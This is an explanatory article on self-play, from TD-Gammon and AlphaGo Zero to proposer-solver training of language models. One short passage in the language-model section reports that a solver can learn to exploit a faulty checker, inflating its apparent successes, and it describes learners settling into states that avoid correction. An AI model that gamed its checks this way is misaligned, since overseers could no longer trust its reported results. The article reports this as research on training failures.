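# Self-play in games from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero, and its use in training language models

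## What self-play is and what it needs

Self-play trains a computer program by having it practise against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the learner's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The method became famous through games. TD-Gammon learned backgammon from random play, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later learned from their own search. All three reached or passed the level of the best human players. Language model researchers now use the term more widely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) applies it to any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents.

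### Learning from a result that comes late

Self-play is nearly always a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, with no teacher to name the right action. Tic-tac-toe is a simple example. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid with X or O, and the first to get three in a row wins. The position on the board is the state, a move is an action, and the reward is given when the game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program's policy is the part that chooses moves, usually by giving each legal move a probability. At the start, it may give every empty square the same probability.

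The difficulty is the delay. X may lose on the eighth move because of a mistake on the third, and the −1 at the end does not single out the move at fault. Many programs therefore also learn a value function, which estimates for each position the final score to expect from there. Imagine a table with a 0 for every unfinished position. After each move, the program shifts the entry for the earlier position a little way toward the entry for the later one:

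V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is a position, s′ is the one that followed it, and α is a small step, say 0.1. The first time X wins, the entry for the position just before the win rises from 0 to 0.1. The next time play takes the same path, the entry for the position before that one rises from 0 to 0.01. Over many games, the updates reach positions closer to the opening, and the program learns to prefer good positions long before anyone has three in a row. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in TD-Gammon. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a table, so a neural network replaces the table and estimates values even for positions that haven't come up before.

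### How a game against oneself becomes training data

In self-play, the program plays both sides. A tic-tac-toe game that X wins on the seventh move passes through seven positions after the empty board, and the program labels each one with the result, +1 from X's side and −1 from O's. A single policy can play both sides if the program swaps the Xs and Os whenever it is O's turn. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats self-play this way, as ordinary single-agent learning plus a rule for swapping the sides.

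Any one label is unreliable, since a poor opening move gets a +1 if the opponent blunders later. Over thousands of games these errors cancel out, and the average label estimates how well each position turns out given how the program currently plays. The labels improve as the program does, because its opponent, a copy of itself, starts to exploit the poor opening.

The copy also has the right strength. How much this matters is clear from the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that the chess master and physics professor Arpad Elo devised. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player who is d points stronger has an expected score, with a draw as half a win, of

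1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which comes to about 0.75 for a gap of 200 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. (A rating means something only within the pool of players that produced it.) Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use the same kind of curve to explain why a much weaker opponent teaches nothing. Once the learner wins almost every game, a small improvement in its play barely changes the results, and the training procedure has nothing to follow. At a gap of 800 points the curve is about 25 times flatter than at zero, and zero is where a copy of the learner keeps it.

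### Six conditions

Tic-tac-toe makes self-play look easy because it supplies nearly everything that the method could ask for. Six conditions matter.

1. An exact and cheap simulator. A few lines of code return the next position after any move, so a million practice games cost only computing time.
2. An exact outcome signal. The rules settle who won, and no play, however strange, can turn a loss into a recorded win.
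3. Opponents or problems of matched difficulty. They keep the result in doubt, and a result that was never in doubt carries no information about what to change.
4. Enough variety of positions. Two copies that repeat the same opening learn nothing about the others, which is why learning programs usually make some of their moves at random.
5. An improvement step. Some procedure has to find better choices than the current policy makes unaided, so that the policy can learn to copy them. In tic-tac-toe it may be enough to look one move ahead and take the position with the highest value; stronger programs search further.
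6. A two-player zero-sum structure. One side gains exactly what the other loses, which is what can turn success against oneself into safety against everyone else.

The last of these needs an argument.

### Why it matters that the game is zero-sum

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In most games this guarantee is weak, because it no longer holds once another player departs from the set. It is much stronger in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players swap sides after every game, so that neither has an advantage, and both use the same equilibrium strategy, each averages zero. No other strategy can beat this one on average, because a player could then gain by switching to it and the pair would not be in equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement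 Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the successes of self-play in chess, Go and poker to the fact that sound self-play methods converge to such an equilibrium. It adds that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. Real programs have limited amounts of both, so they only approximate an equilibrium strategy.

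The argument fails where players gain by cooperating. Such games can have many equilibria, each with its own conventions, and a convention that two copies have settled on may be useless with any other partner. Language is the clearest example that Bakhtin and colleagues give, since agents that learned from scratch to talk to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The zero-sum condition is not absolute, though, since Bakhtin and colleagues also count six-player poker, a highly adversarial game, among the successes.

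Self-play can miss the equilibrium even in a two-player zero-sum game, for example when each new version trains only against the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the second will learn to always play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this kind of self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats the last one also beats all earlier ones. This is true when players can be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, in which case the game is called transitive. They prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few games are purely one or the other.

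The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to choose each option a third of the time. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures distance from equilibrium by exploitability, which is the average score of the best possible opponent when it plays each side half of the time. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. Someone who plays rock half of the time and the others a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half of the games and loses a quarter. A player at equilibrium has an exploitability of 0, so no opponent can beat it on average, but it also only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

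One old remedy for the circling is fictitious play, which looks for the best reply to the average of all past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper is also the best reply to an even mixture of rock and paper, so scissors becomes the best reply only once paper makes up enough of the average. The versions keep cycling through the three moves, more and more slowly, while their average approaches one third of each. Another remedy, double oracle, computes the equilibrium among the versions found so far and trains the next one against it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, this method adds rock, paper and scissors one after another, and the equilibrium among the three is the correct solution.

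Self-play is more reliable in chess, Go and tic-tac-toe, because both players see the whole board and move in turn. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play has been proved to converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of this type, but it can oscillate in games with hidden information, such as poker. Hiding a move matters in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces the next move loses, but not in chess, where announcing the best move gives the opponent no advantage.

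Circling may not need as elaborate a remedy as researchers once thought. Rudolph and colleagues ran 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which the players cannot see each other's marks. Algorithms from the fictitious-play and double-oracle families did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, which make a move more probable when it turns out well. The generic methods also limit the size of each change and give the policy a small bonus for staying random. That bonus pulls the policy straight toward the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but only roughly toward it in most games. The five games were small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Still, it suggests that earlier researchers gave up on simple self-play partly because they had tuned it badly.

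### Language models as proposers and solvers

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, most of it written by people. The model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. After this pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, including a proof or a computer program.

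Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, with the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and each new piece of text as an action. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, and the update makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no score differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. It therefore matters that the questions match the model's ability, for much the same reason as in the Elo curve.

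People usually supply the training questions, but in the wider kind of self-play a model acting as proposer writes them, and a solver tries to answer them. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give a general scheme that covers several such systems. Both roles start as copies of one pretrained model. The proposer writes a problem, the solver makes several attempts, and a checker, or a substitute such as a vote among the attempts, scores them. Reinforcement learning then updates both roles, rewarding the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, often those the solver gets right about half the time. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) presents this line of work as extending AlphaZero's approach to open-ended domains.

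This setup only partly resembles a board game. If proposer and solver played a true zero-sum game, the proposer could win every time by writing impossible problems. Designers instead reward it for problems of middling difficulty, but this gives up the guarantee that comes with two opposed players. The model also doesn't start from scratch. Even the "zero-data" systems, which use no human-written problems, begin with a model pretrained on human text. Its "environment" is open-ended language, as *SPADE* (2026) puts it, rather than a game with a rulebook.

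Much therefore depends on what checks the answers in place of a game's rules. Chen and colleagues rank the options from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, then tests and the results of running code, then trained judges, then the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Across the 1,250 papers in their survey, stronger self-improvement tends to go with a more reliable signal, although they call this a qualitative pattern and did not measure it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver can learn to exploit a faulty checker, and that the false successes then also distort any choice of new problems based on how well the solver is doing.

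The proposer can also fail at its job of providing suitable difficulty and variety. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), proposer-solver systems improve fast at first, then become unstable or collapse within a few rounds as the proposer drifts toward trivial or unsolvable problems. Yu and colleagues say that a model with a fixed stock of knowledge also tends to write problems that are increasingly alike. They showed the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time, from a pool equal to 5% of a public question set, and trained the solver on the same pool alongside the synthetic problems. A model with 8 billion parameters then averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, against 53.7 after self-play without human examples and 49.9 before either kind of training. Because both roles received the human examples, that comparison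 alone cannot show how much of the three-point gain came from better problems and how much from the solver's direct practice on human ones.

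## TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon from random play

Self-play is much older than TD-Gammon. In 1955, Arthur Samuel of IBM finished a checkers program that could learn, and he showed it on television the next year. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted terms, such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel wrote the terms by hand, and the program learned most of the weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha did badly three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

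Alpha corrected its score for a position by comparing it with the score it computed a move later, after looking ahead again. Sutton (1988) calls this the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method. Samuel noticed that a program could make its earlier scores agree with its later ones by using a score unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the checkerboard. He guarded against this by including one term, the difference in pieces, that learning could not alter. After 28 games of self-play the program was approaching the standard of "a better-than-average player", though Samuel found the learning erratic.

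Donald Michie's MENACE (1961) learned tic-tac-toe without a computer. It used 287 matchboxes, one for each essentially different position the opening player could face, filled with beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. Michie shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the bead that rolled to the front determined the move. After a win he added three beads of the chosen colour to each box used in the game, after a draw he added one, and after a loss he removed the chosen bead. MENACE learned from games against a human, but *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) also describes a computer simulation that learned by self-play, with both sides learning at once. Both sides were close to expert play after a few hundred games.

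Neither approach was easy to extend to harder games. MENACE needed a box for every position, and Samuel's program could only weigh terms that a person had already thought of. Samuel moved toward learning from published games. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he judged an improved version of this method much superior to his earlier one, though the program still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) say that the field generally abandoned self-play because of problems of scale and weak internal representations. They add that self-play programs usually developed eccentric strategies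 that did poorly against experts.

### From a board to a move

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their own checkers off the board wins. A lone checker on a point is a "blot", and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent from landing there. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken any checkers off wins a "gammon", which counts double.

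Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so a program that looks ahead has to consider some 400 continuations at every turn. This made the deep search that worked in chess infeasible, so programmers tried to copy how experts judge positions. Gerald Tesauro of IBM did this with Neurogammon, a neural network he trained on recorded expert games, which won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His next network learned without expert games, and *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) explains how it worked.

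The network receives the board as 198 numbers. Each of the 24 points has four numbers for White's checkers and four for Black's, 192 in all. The first three of each four indicate one, two or three checkers, and the fourth counts any beyond three. The other six numbers give the checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, the checkers already off the board, and whose turn it is. These inputs go to a layer of "hidden units", 40 of them in the largest network. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Each output does the same with the values of the hidden units. The simplest version has a single output, which estimates White's chance of winning. The network for the full game has four, for an ordinary win or a gammon by either side.

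To choose a move, the program feeds the network the position that would follow each legal move and compares the estimates. White makes the move with the highest estimate and Black the one with the lowest, so a single network plays both sides. The program never picks a worse-rated move in order to explore. The network's weights are random at first, so the moves are effectively random too. These early games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with about 50 to 60 for games between competent players.

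### The TD(λ) update

After each move, the program changes every weight in the network by the following rule, which Sutton had proposed in 1988:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with the sum running from k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at step t, and w(t) is its list of weights. The difference in square brackets, which the tic-tac-toe rule also used, is the error. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much the estimate for position k would rise if each weight rose slightly, which shows which weights to change and in which direction. Tesauro set the step size α to 0.1. λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far back the correction reaches. At 0.7, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before gets 70%, the one before that 49%, and so on. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

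Suppose a very short game has three positions, with White's chance of winning estimated at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, and White then wins, which counts as 1. For simplicity, suppose each position has a single weight of its own, equal to its estimate. The gradient of each estimate is then 1 for its own weight and 0 for the others.

| Event | Error | Change to position 1 | Change to position 2 | Change to position 3 |
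|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 arises | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | −0.0100 | | |
| Position 3 arises | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 | +0.0210 | +0.030 | |
| White wins | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 | +0.0147 | +0.021 | +0.03 |
| New estimate | | 0.5257 | 0.451 | 0.73 |

The win produces an error of 0.3. The update adds a tenth of that, 0.03, to the estimate for position 3 and smaller amounts to the estimates for the two positions before it. If λ were 0, each step would change only the latest position's estimate, as in the tic-tac-toe table of the previous section, and the estimate for position 1 would fall to 0.49 even though White won. If λ were 1, all three estimates would move a tenth of the way toward the final result, to 0.55, 0.46 and 0.73.

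Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, and TD-Gammon's network uses the same weights to evaluate all of them, so correcting its estimate for one position also shifts its estimates for similar positions.

Tesauro had little reason to expect the method to work. Proofs that TD(λ) converges covered only linear networks, which have no hidden units, and only the prediction of a process that the predictions do not affect. In self-play, every change to the network changes the moves and therefore the positions it learns from. Tesauro worried that the network might settle on a self-consistent but bad strategy. He trained a network on whole games mainly as a baseline for more sensible approaches.

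### What the network learned

The best network given only the raw board as input had 40 hidden units. It played 200,000 training games against itself, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Tesauro then tested it over 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program of typical commercial strength. Untrained networks won about 1% of such games, and this one won 66.2%. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% and an expert about 75%. The result doesn't reflect the network's rather poor racing, because Gammontool moved for both sides once they had passed each other and only a race remained.

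Tesauro also trained networks with the same encoding on over 15,000 positions for which he, an expert player, had chosen the best move. These networks agreed with the expert more often than the self-taught ones did on a separate set of test positions. But the best of them won only 59.4% against Gammontool, and it won 45% of 10,000 games against the best self-taught network. Tesauro suggests that one reason is that a network imitating an expert gets into the complicated positions experts like without being able to handle them, while a self-taught network at least gets practice in the positions its own style leads to. The self-taught network won exactly half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which had hand-made features as well as expert training.

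Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the input. They measure things that an expert would look for, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance of being hit. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Tesauro reports that a network with these features and 80 hidden units won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon after more than 300,000 games. This was the basis for TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions, which played a series of matches against some of the best players in the world. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, lists them:

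| Version | Training games | Search during play | Opponents | Result in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | none | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | −13 in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | two-ply | several top players | −7 in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | two-ply | Robertie | −1 in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | three-ply | Neil Kazaros | +6 in 20 games |

In two-ply search, the program took its four or five most promising moves and also considered every roll the opponent might get and the best reply to each. It used search only to pick moves in play, and its learning method did not change. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later learned from their own search.

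Robertie, a former world champion, trailed the program until the last game of their 40-game session. These samples are too small to settle who was better, because dice matter so much in backgammon and players can double the stakes. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that Robertie thought version 2.1 came within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and that he would favour it against any of them in a long session because it never gets tired. In a later analysis of individual decisions, Tesauro found that version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top players in moving the checkers and a slight edge in doubling.

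TD-Gammon reached world-class strength by combining self-play with features from experts and conventionally programmed search. The network that learned from the raw board through self-play alone matched the best earlier programs but played well below the best humans. To decide when to double the stakes, Tesauro fed the trained network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. Even the raw encoding reflects some thought about the game, since it uses a unit to distinguish a single checker, a blot that the opponent can hit, from two, which make a safe point. But the network had to learn that blots are dangerous. When Tesauro inspected its hidden units, he found one that roughly measured who was ahead in the race and another that measured the prospects for an attack, the kind of features Samuel had hoped a program would one day discover for itself.

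Self-play also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This "slotting" leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent doesn't hit it, the player can soon build a strong position. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon analysis that rated it better to "split" the two checkers on the 24 point by moving one to the 23 point. The analysis used a rollout, in which the program plays out each option thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. A few top players did well with the split in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. The raw-board network of 1992 had already rated splitting above slotting, so the idea did not depend on the expert features.

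### Tesauro's explanations

Tesauro gives five reasons why such a simple method got so far. Three of them concern the dice.

TD-Gammon didn't need to make random moves, because the dice kept taking the players into positions that neither would have chosen. In a game without chance, a program that always makes the move it rates highest will play the same few games over and over. It may end up with what Tesauro calls "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Earlier researchers had seen problems of this kind in checkers and Go.

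The dice also help bring every game to an end, as does the rule that checkers only move forward unless an opponent hits them. Two random players will finish a game of backgammon within several thousand moves at most. In a game without chance, they might repeat the same positions forever, unless the rules forbid it, and there would be no result to learn from.

Because backgammon uses dice, moving one checker slightly usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. A neural network can learn a smooth function like this more easily than one with abrupt jumps. In chess, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and moving a single pawn one square can change the result.

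Tesauro's fourth reason is that the network could learn simple ideas first. In the first few thousand games it learned that blots are bad and that hitting the opponent and holding points are good. These ideas are linear, meaning that each feature of the board has a fixed value whatever else is on it. Linear rules were enough to play better than a typical human beginner. The network learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games. For example, holding the 7 point is useful for blocking early in the game but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home.

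TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, while good play depends on differences of about a hundredth. The network could still choose moves well because the positions a player chooses between on any turn are nearly the same, and it misjudged them all by a similar amount. In an example from Tesauro (1992), move A wins with probability 0.846 and move B with probability 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 for A and 0.843 for B is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while much worse estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 lead to the right one.

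### Hill-climbing instead of temporal differences

If TD-Gammon's success owed so much to backgammon itself, a cruder way of learning might have done nearly as well. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University tested this with hill-climbing, which uses neither temporal differences nor gradients. They took a network much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and set all the weights to zero. In each round they copied the current champion, added a little random noise to the copy's weights and let the two play a few games. If the copy won enough of them, three out of four at first and seven out of eight by the end, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's. To reduce the influence of luck, the two played their games in pairs, using the same dice for both games and swapping sides in between.

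The champion won none of its games at the start against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices, but won 40% after 100,000 rounds. Pollack and Blair's best players reached about 45%. In an early paper on the experiment, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had been "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. In the more cautious 1998 article, they conceded that it provided "some advantage" but still gave most of the credit to self-play and the nature of backgammon.

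They offer two pieces of evidence for this view. In one experiment, they had the network play against a fixed player from their first run instead of the champion. The network learned fast against a weak opponent but slowed as it began to win most games, and it learned very slowly against a strong opponent until it began to win some. A version that played against its own champion did better than all of these, because its chance of winning stayed near one half.

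The second piece of evidence is how often the lead can change hands. Pollack and Blair took positions from games between two copies of their final network and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Nearly every move in backgammon can still affect who wins. In Monopoly, which also has dice, an early lead tends to grow until the result is no longer in doubt, and a learner gains almost nothing from the moves after that.

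### Mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair also ask why self-play had failed so often in other games. They describe learning as a second game, played on top of the board game, between a teacher and a student. The teacher gains by exposing the student's weaknesses, and the student gains by avoiding correction. In self-play, the same program fills both roles. In their experiment, the altered copy is the teacher and the champion is the student, whose weights change only if the copy clearly beats it.

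A program can avoid correction without getting any better. In chess, it can always play for a draw, or stick to one narrow kind of game in which the teacher has few chances to find a mistake. Where draws are impossible, two copies might take turns losing by making bad moves early on, so that every contest ends level. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training doesn't correct behaviour that the results don't penalize. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes "mediocre stable states", which are equilibria of the learning game even though the play in the actual game is poor. A similar problem arises in schools when students give good evaluations to a teacher for not asking harder questions, and in language-model systems when the proposer drifts toward trivial problems.

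On this account, backgammon blocks each of these ways out. It has no draws, and the dice keep players from settling into a narrow style. Throwing a game is also difficult, because a few bad early moves rarely give the opponent an easy win. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. Pollack and Blair changed the learning method but kept the game, and finding out which features of backgammon matter would require changing the game.

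### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair judged their players to be about as strong as Tesauro's 1992 networks, but they did not have Gammontool or Neurogammon and so could not test against a common opponent. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested his old networks against PUBEVAL for 10,000 games each, this time letting them play the races themselves. The network with 20 hidden units, nearly identical in design to Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7%, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. Tesauro estimated that the gap between 56% and the 40–45% won by Pollack and Blair's players equals 400 to 550 rating points in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

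Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only the linear part of the game. PUBEVAL consists of two linear scoring functions, one of them for races, so a network that had learned anything beyond linear rules ought to beat it. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his network won no more than 41% of its games against PUBEVAL, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With small weights, a hidden unit does little more than add up its inputs, so the whole network behaves like a linear function. He presented this as a working hypothesis and left open whether hill-climbing might get further with much more time.

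These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that temporal-difference learning was inessential, since it accounts for the difference between a player that loses to PUBEVAL and one that beats it. But they don't contradict the rest of Pollack and Blair's argument. Random changes and a few games per round were enough to take a network from no wins to 40%, which Tesauro agreed was surprising, and which is hard to explain unless backgammon is unusually easy to learn by self-play. That explanation also fits Tesauro's observation that the network learns linear rules first and that these already beat beginners.

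### Where the method might not work

Tesauro did not expect TD-Gammon's method to transfer easily to chess or Go. He wrote in 1995 that the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it than in backgammon, so a network that had learned only linear rules might play worse than a beginner and have no useful base to build on. Those games also lack dice, so training would need another source of randomness, such as random starting positions or moves drawn at random. Early experiments with Othello and Go had already shown that this was important.

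Tesauro warned more generally that problems outside games, such as controlling a robot's motors or trading in financial markets, lack the fast, exact simulator that backgammon has. A trading program may have only a fixed amount of historical data, and a robot may first have to learn what its motor commands do to its arm. Tesauro therefore recommended starting with tasks in which a computer can simulate most or all of the surroundings, such as planning a robot's path, where choosing the route is harder than following it.

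## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned from their own search

Tesauro did not expect his method to transfer easily to games such as Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Programs that learned Go through temporal-difference learning and self-play, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

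DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, got much further with AlphaGo, which first learned from human games. Silver and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human player's move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. They then improved this network by reinforcement learning through self-play, and trained a second one, the value network, to predict who would win the first network's games against itself. AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used both networks. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

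*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random play, with little more than the rules.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the stones on the board now and at the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. The history matters because the rules forbid repeating a position. The network outputs a set of probabilities p, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. Its weights, θ, are random at first.

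The program plays games against itself, and before every move it runs a search guided by the network. It stores each position with the move probabilities π that the search produced. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to predict π and z from the position alone. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

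The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Older Go programs used this method to judge positions by playing fast, partly random games from them to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value estimate instead. The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. Each branch a has a prior probability P(a) from the network, a visit count N(a), and an average value Q(a), which is 0 until the first visit. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest

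Q(a) + k P(a) √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

where ΣN is the number of visits to all the branches from that position and k is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, and the network evaluates it once. The program then goes back up the path, adds 1 to each visit count and averages the new value into each Q, changing its sign from one level to the next because what is good for one player is bad for the other. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The visit counts at the root determine π, with the most visited moves getting the highest probability.

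### A position with three legal moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that every evaluation is 0 after A, 0.4 after B and −0.2 after C, from the perspective of the player choosing the move. In a real search these values would vary as the tree grew. With k set to 1, the scores for ten simulations are as follows.

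| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.200 | B |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.612 | 0.283 | B |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.346 | B |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.400 | B |
| 6 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 0.447 | A |
| 7 | 0.408 | 0.547 | 0.490 | B |
| 8 | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.529 | B |
| 9 | 0.471 | 0.521 | 0.566 | C |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.100 | B |

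All the scores are 0 at the start, and the tie here goes to A, the move with the highest prior. By simulation 9, C has gone unvisited for so long that its score is the highest, but one visit shows that it is a poor move. The final visit counts are 2, 7 and 1, so π is 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The search has moved the highest probability from A to B.

Training minimizes the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

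The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network had put this position at v = 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The middle term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often. Here it is

−(0.2 log 0.5 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) ≈ 1.14

Its lowest possible value is about 0.80, which the network would reach by matching π exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant c of 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize individual positions. Without that term, the loss for this position is about 1.95.

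The network computes a raw score for each move, then converts the scores to probabilities. The middle term changes each raw score in proportion to π − p, so it raises B's by 0.4 units and lowers A's by 0.3 and C's by 0.1. The first term raises v. If the position comes up again, the search will start with more weight on B and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

### Why this is not just copying

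AlphaGo Zero's network learns from two targets that each contain information missing from its own output, since a network trained to predict its own output would learn nothing new.

The search produces move probabilities, π, that can improve on the network's initial ones. The rules determine exactly which position follows from each move, so the search can find a strong reply by the opponent that the network's initial estimate missed. Positions a few moves later are often easier to judge because less remains undecided. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it by the rules instead of using the network's estimate.

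The other training target is z, which comes from the final score of a game played to the end. If the network overrates some kind of position, players who reach it will lose more often than the network predicted, and the value term will lower the estimate. Both players choose their moves by search, so z also measures how a position turns out under stronger play than the network would produce without search.

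*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) describes the improvement mathematically. The visit counts approximate the solution of an optimization problem, which *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes as finding the probabilities q that maximize

Σ q(a) Q(a) − (C / √N) KL(P ‖ q)

The sum is the expected value of a move drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals the network's prior P and grows as the two differ more. Setting q equal to P therefore incurs no penalty, so the best q never has a lower expected value than P, at least by the search's own estimates. In the three-move example, with C = 1 and N = 10, the best q is about 0.29, 0.63 and 0.08, fairly close to the visit shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The penalty shrinks as the number of simulations grows. With 1,600 simulations and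 the same values, B would get about 96%.

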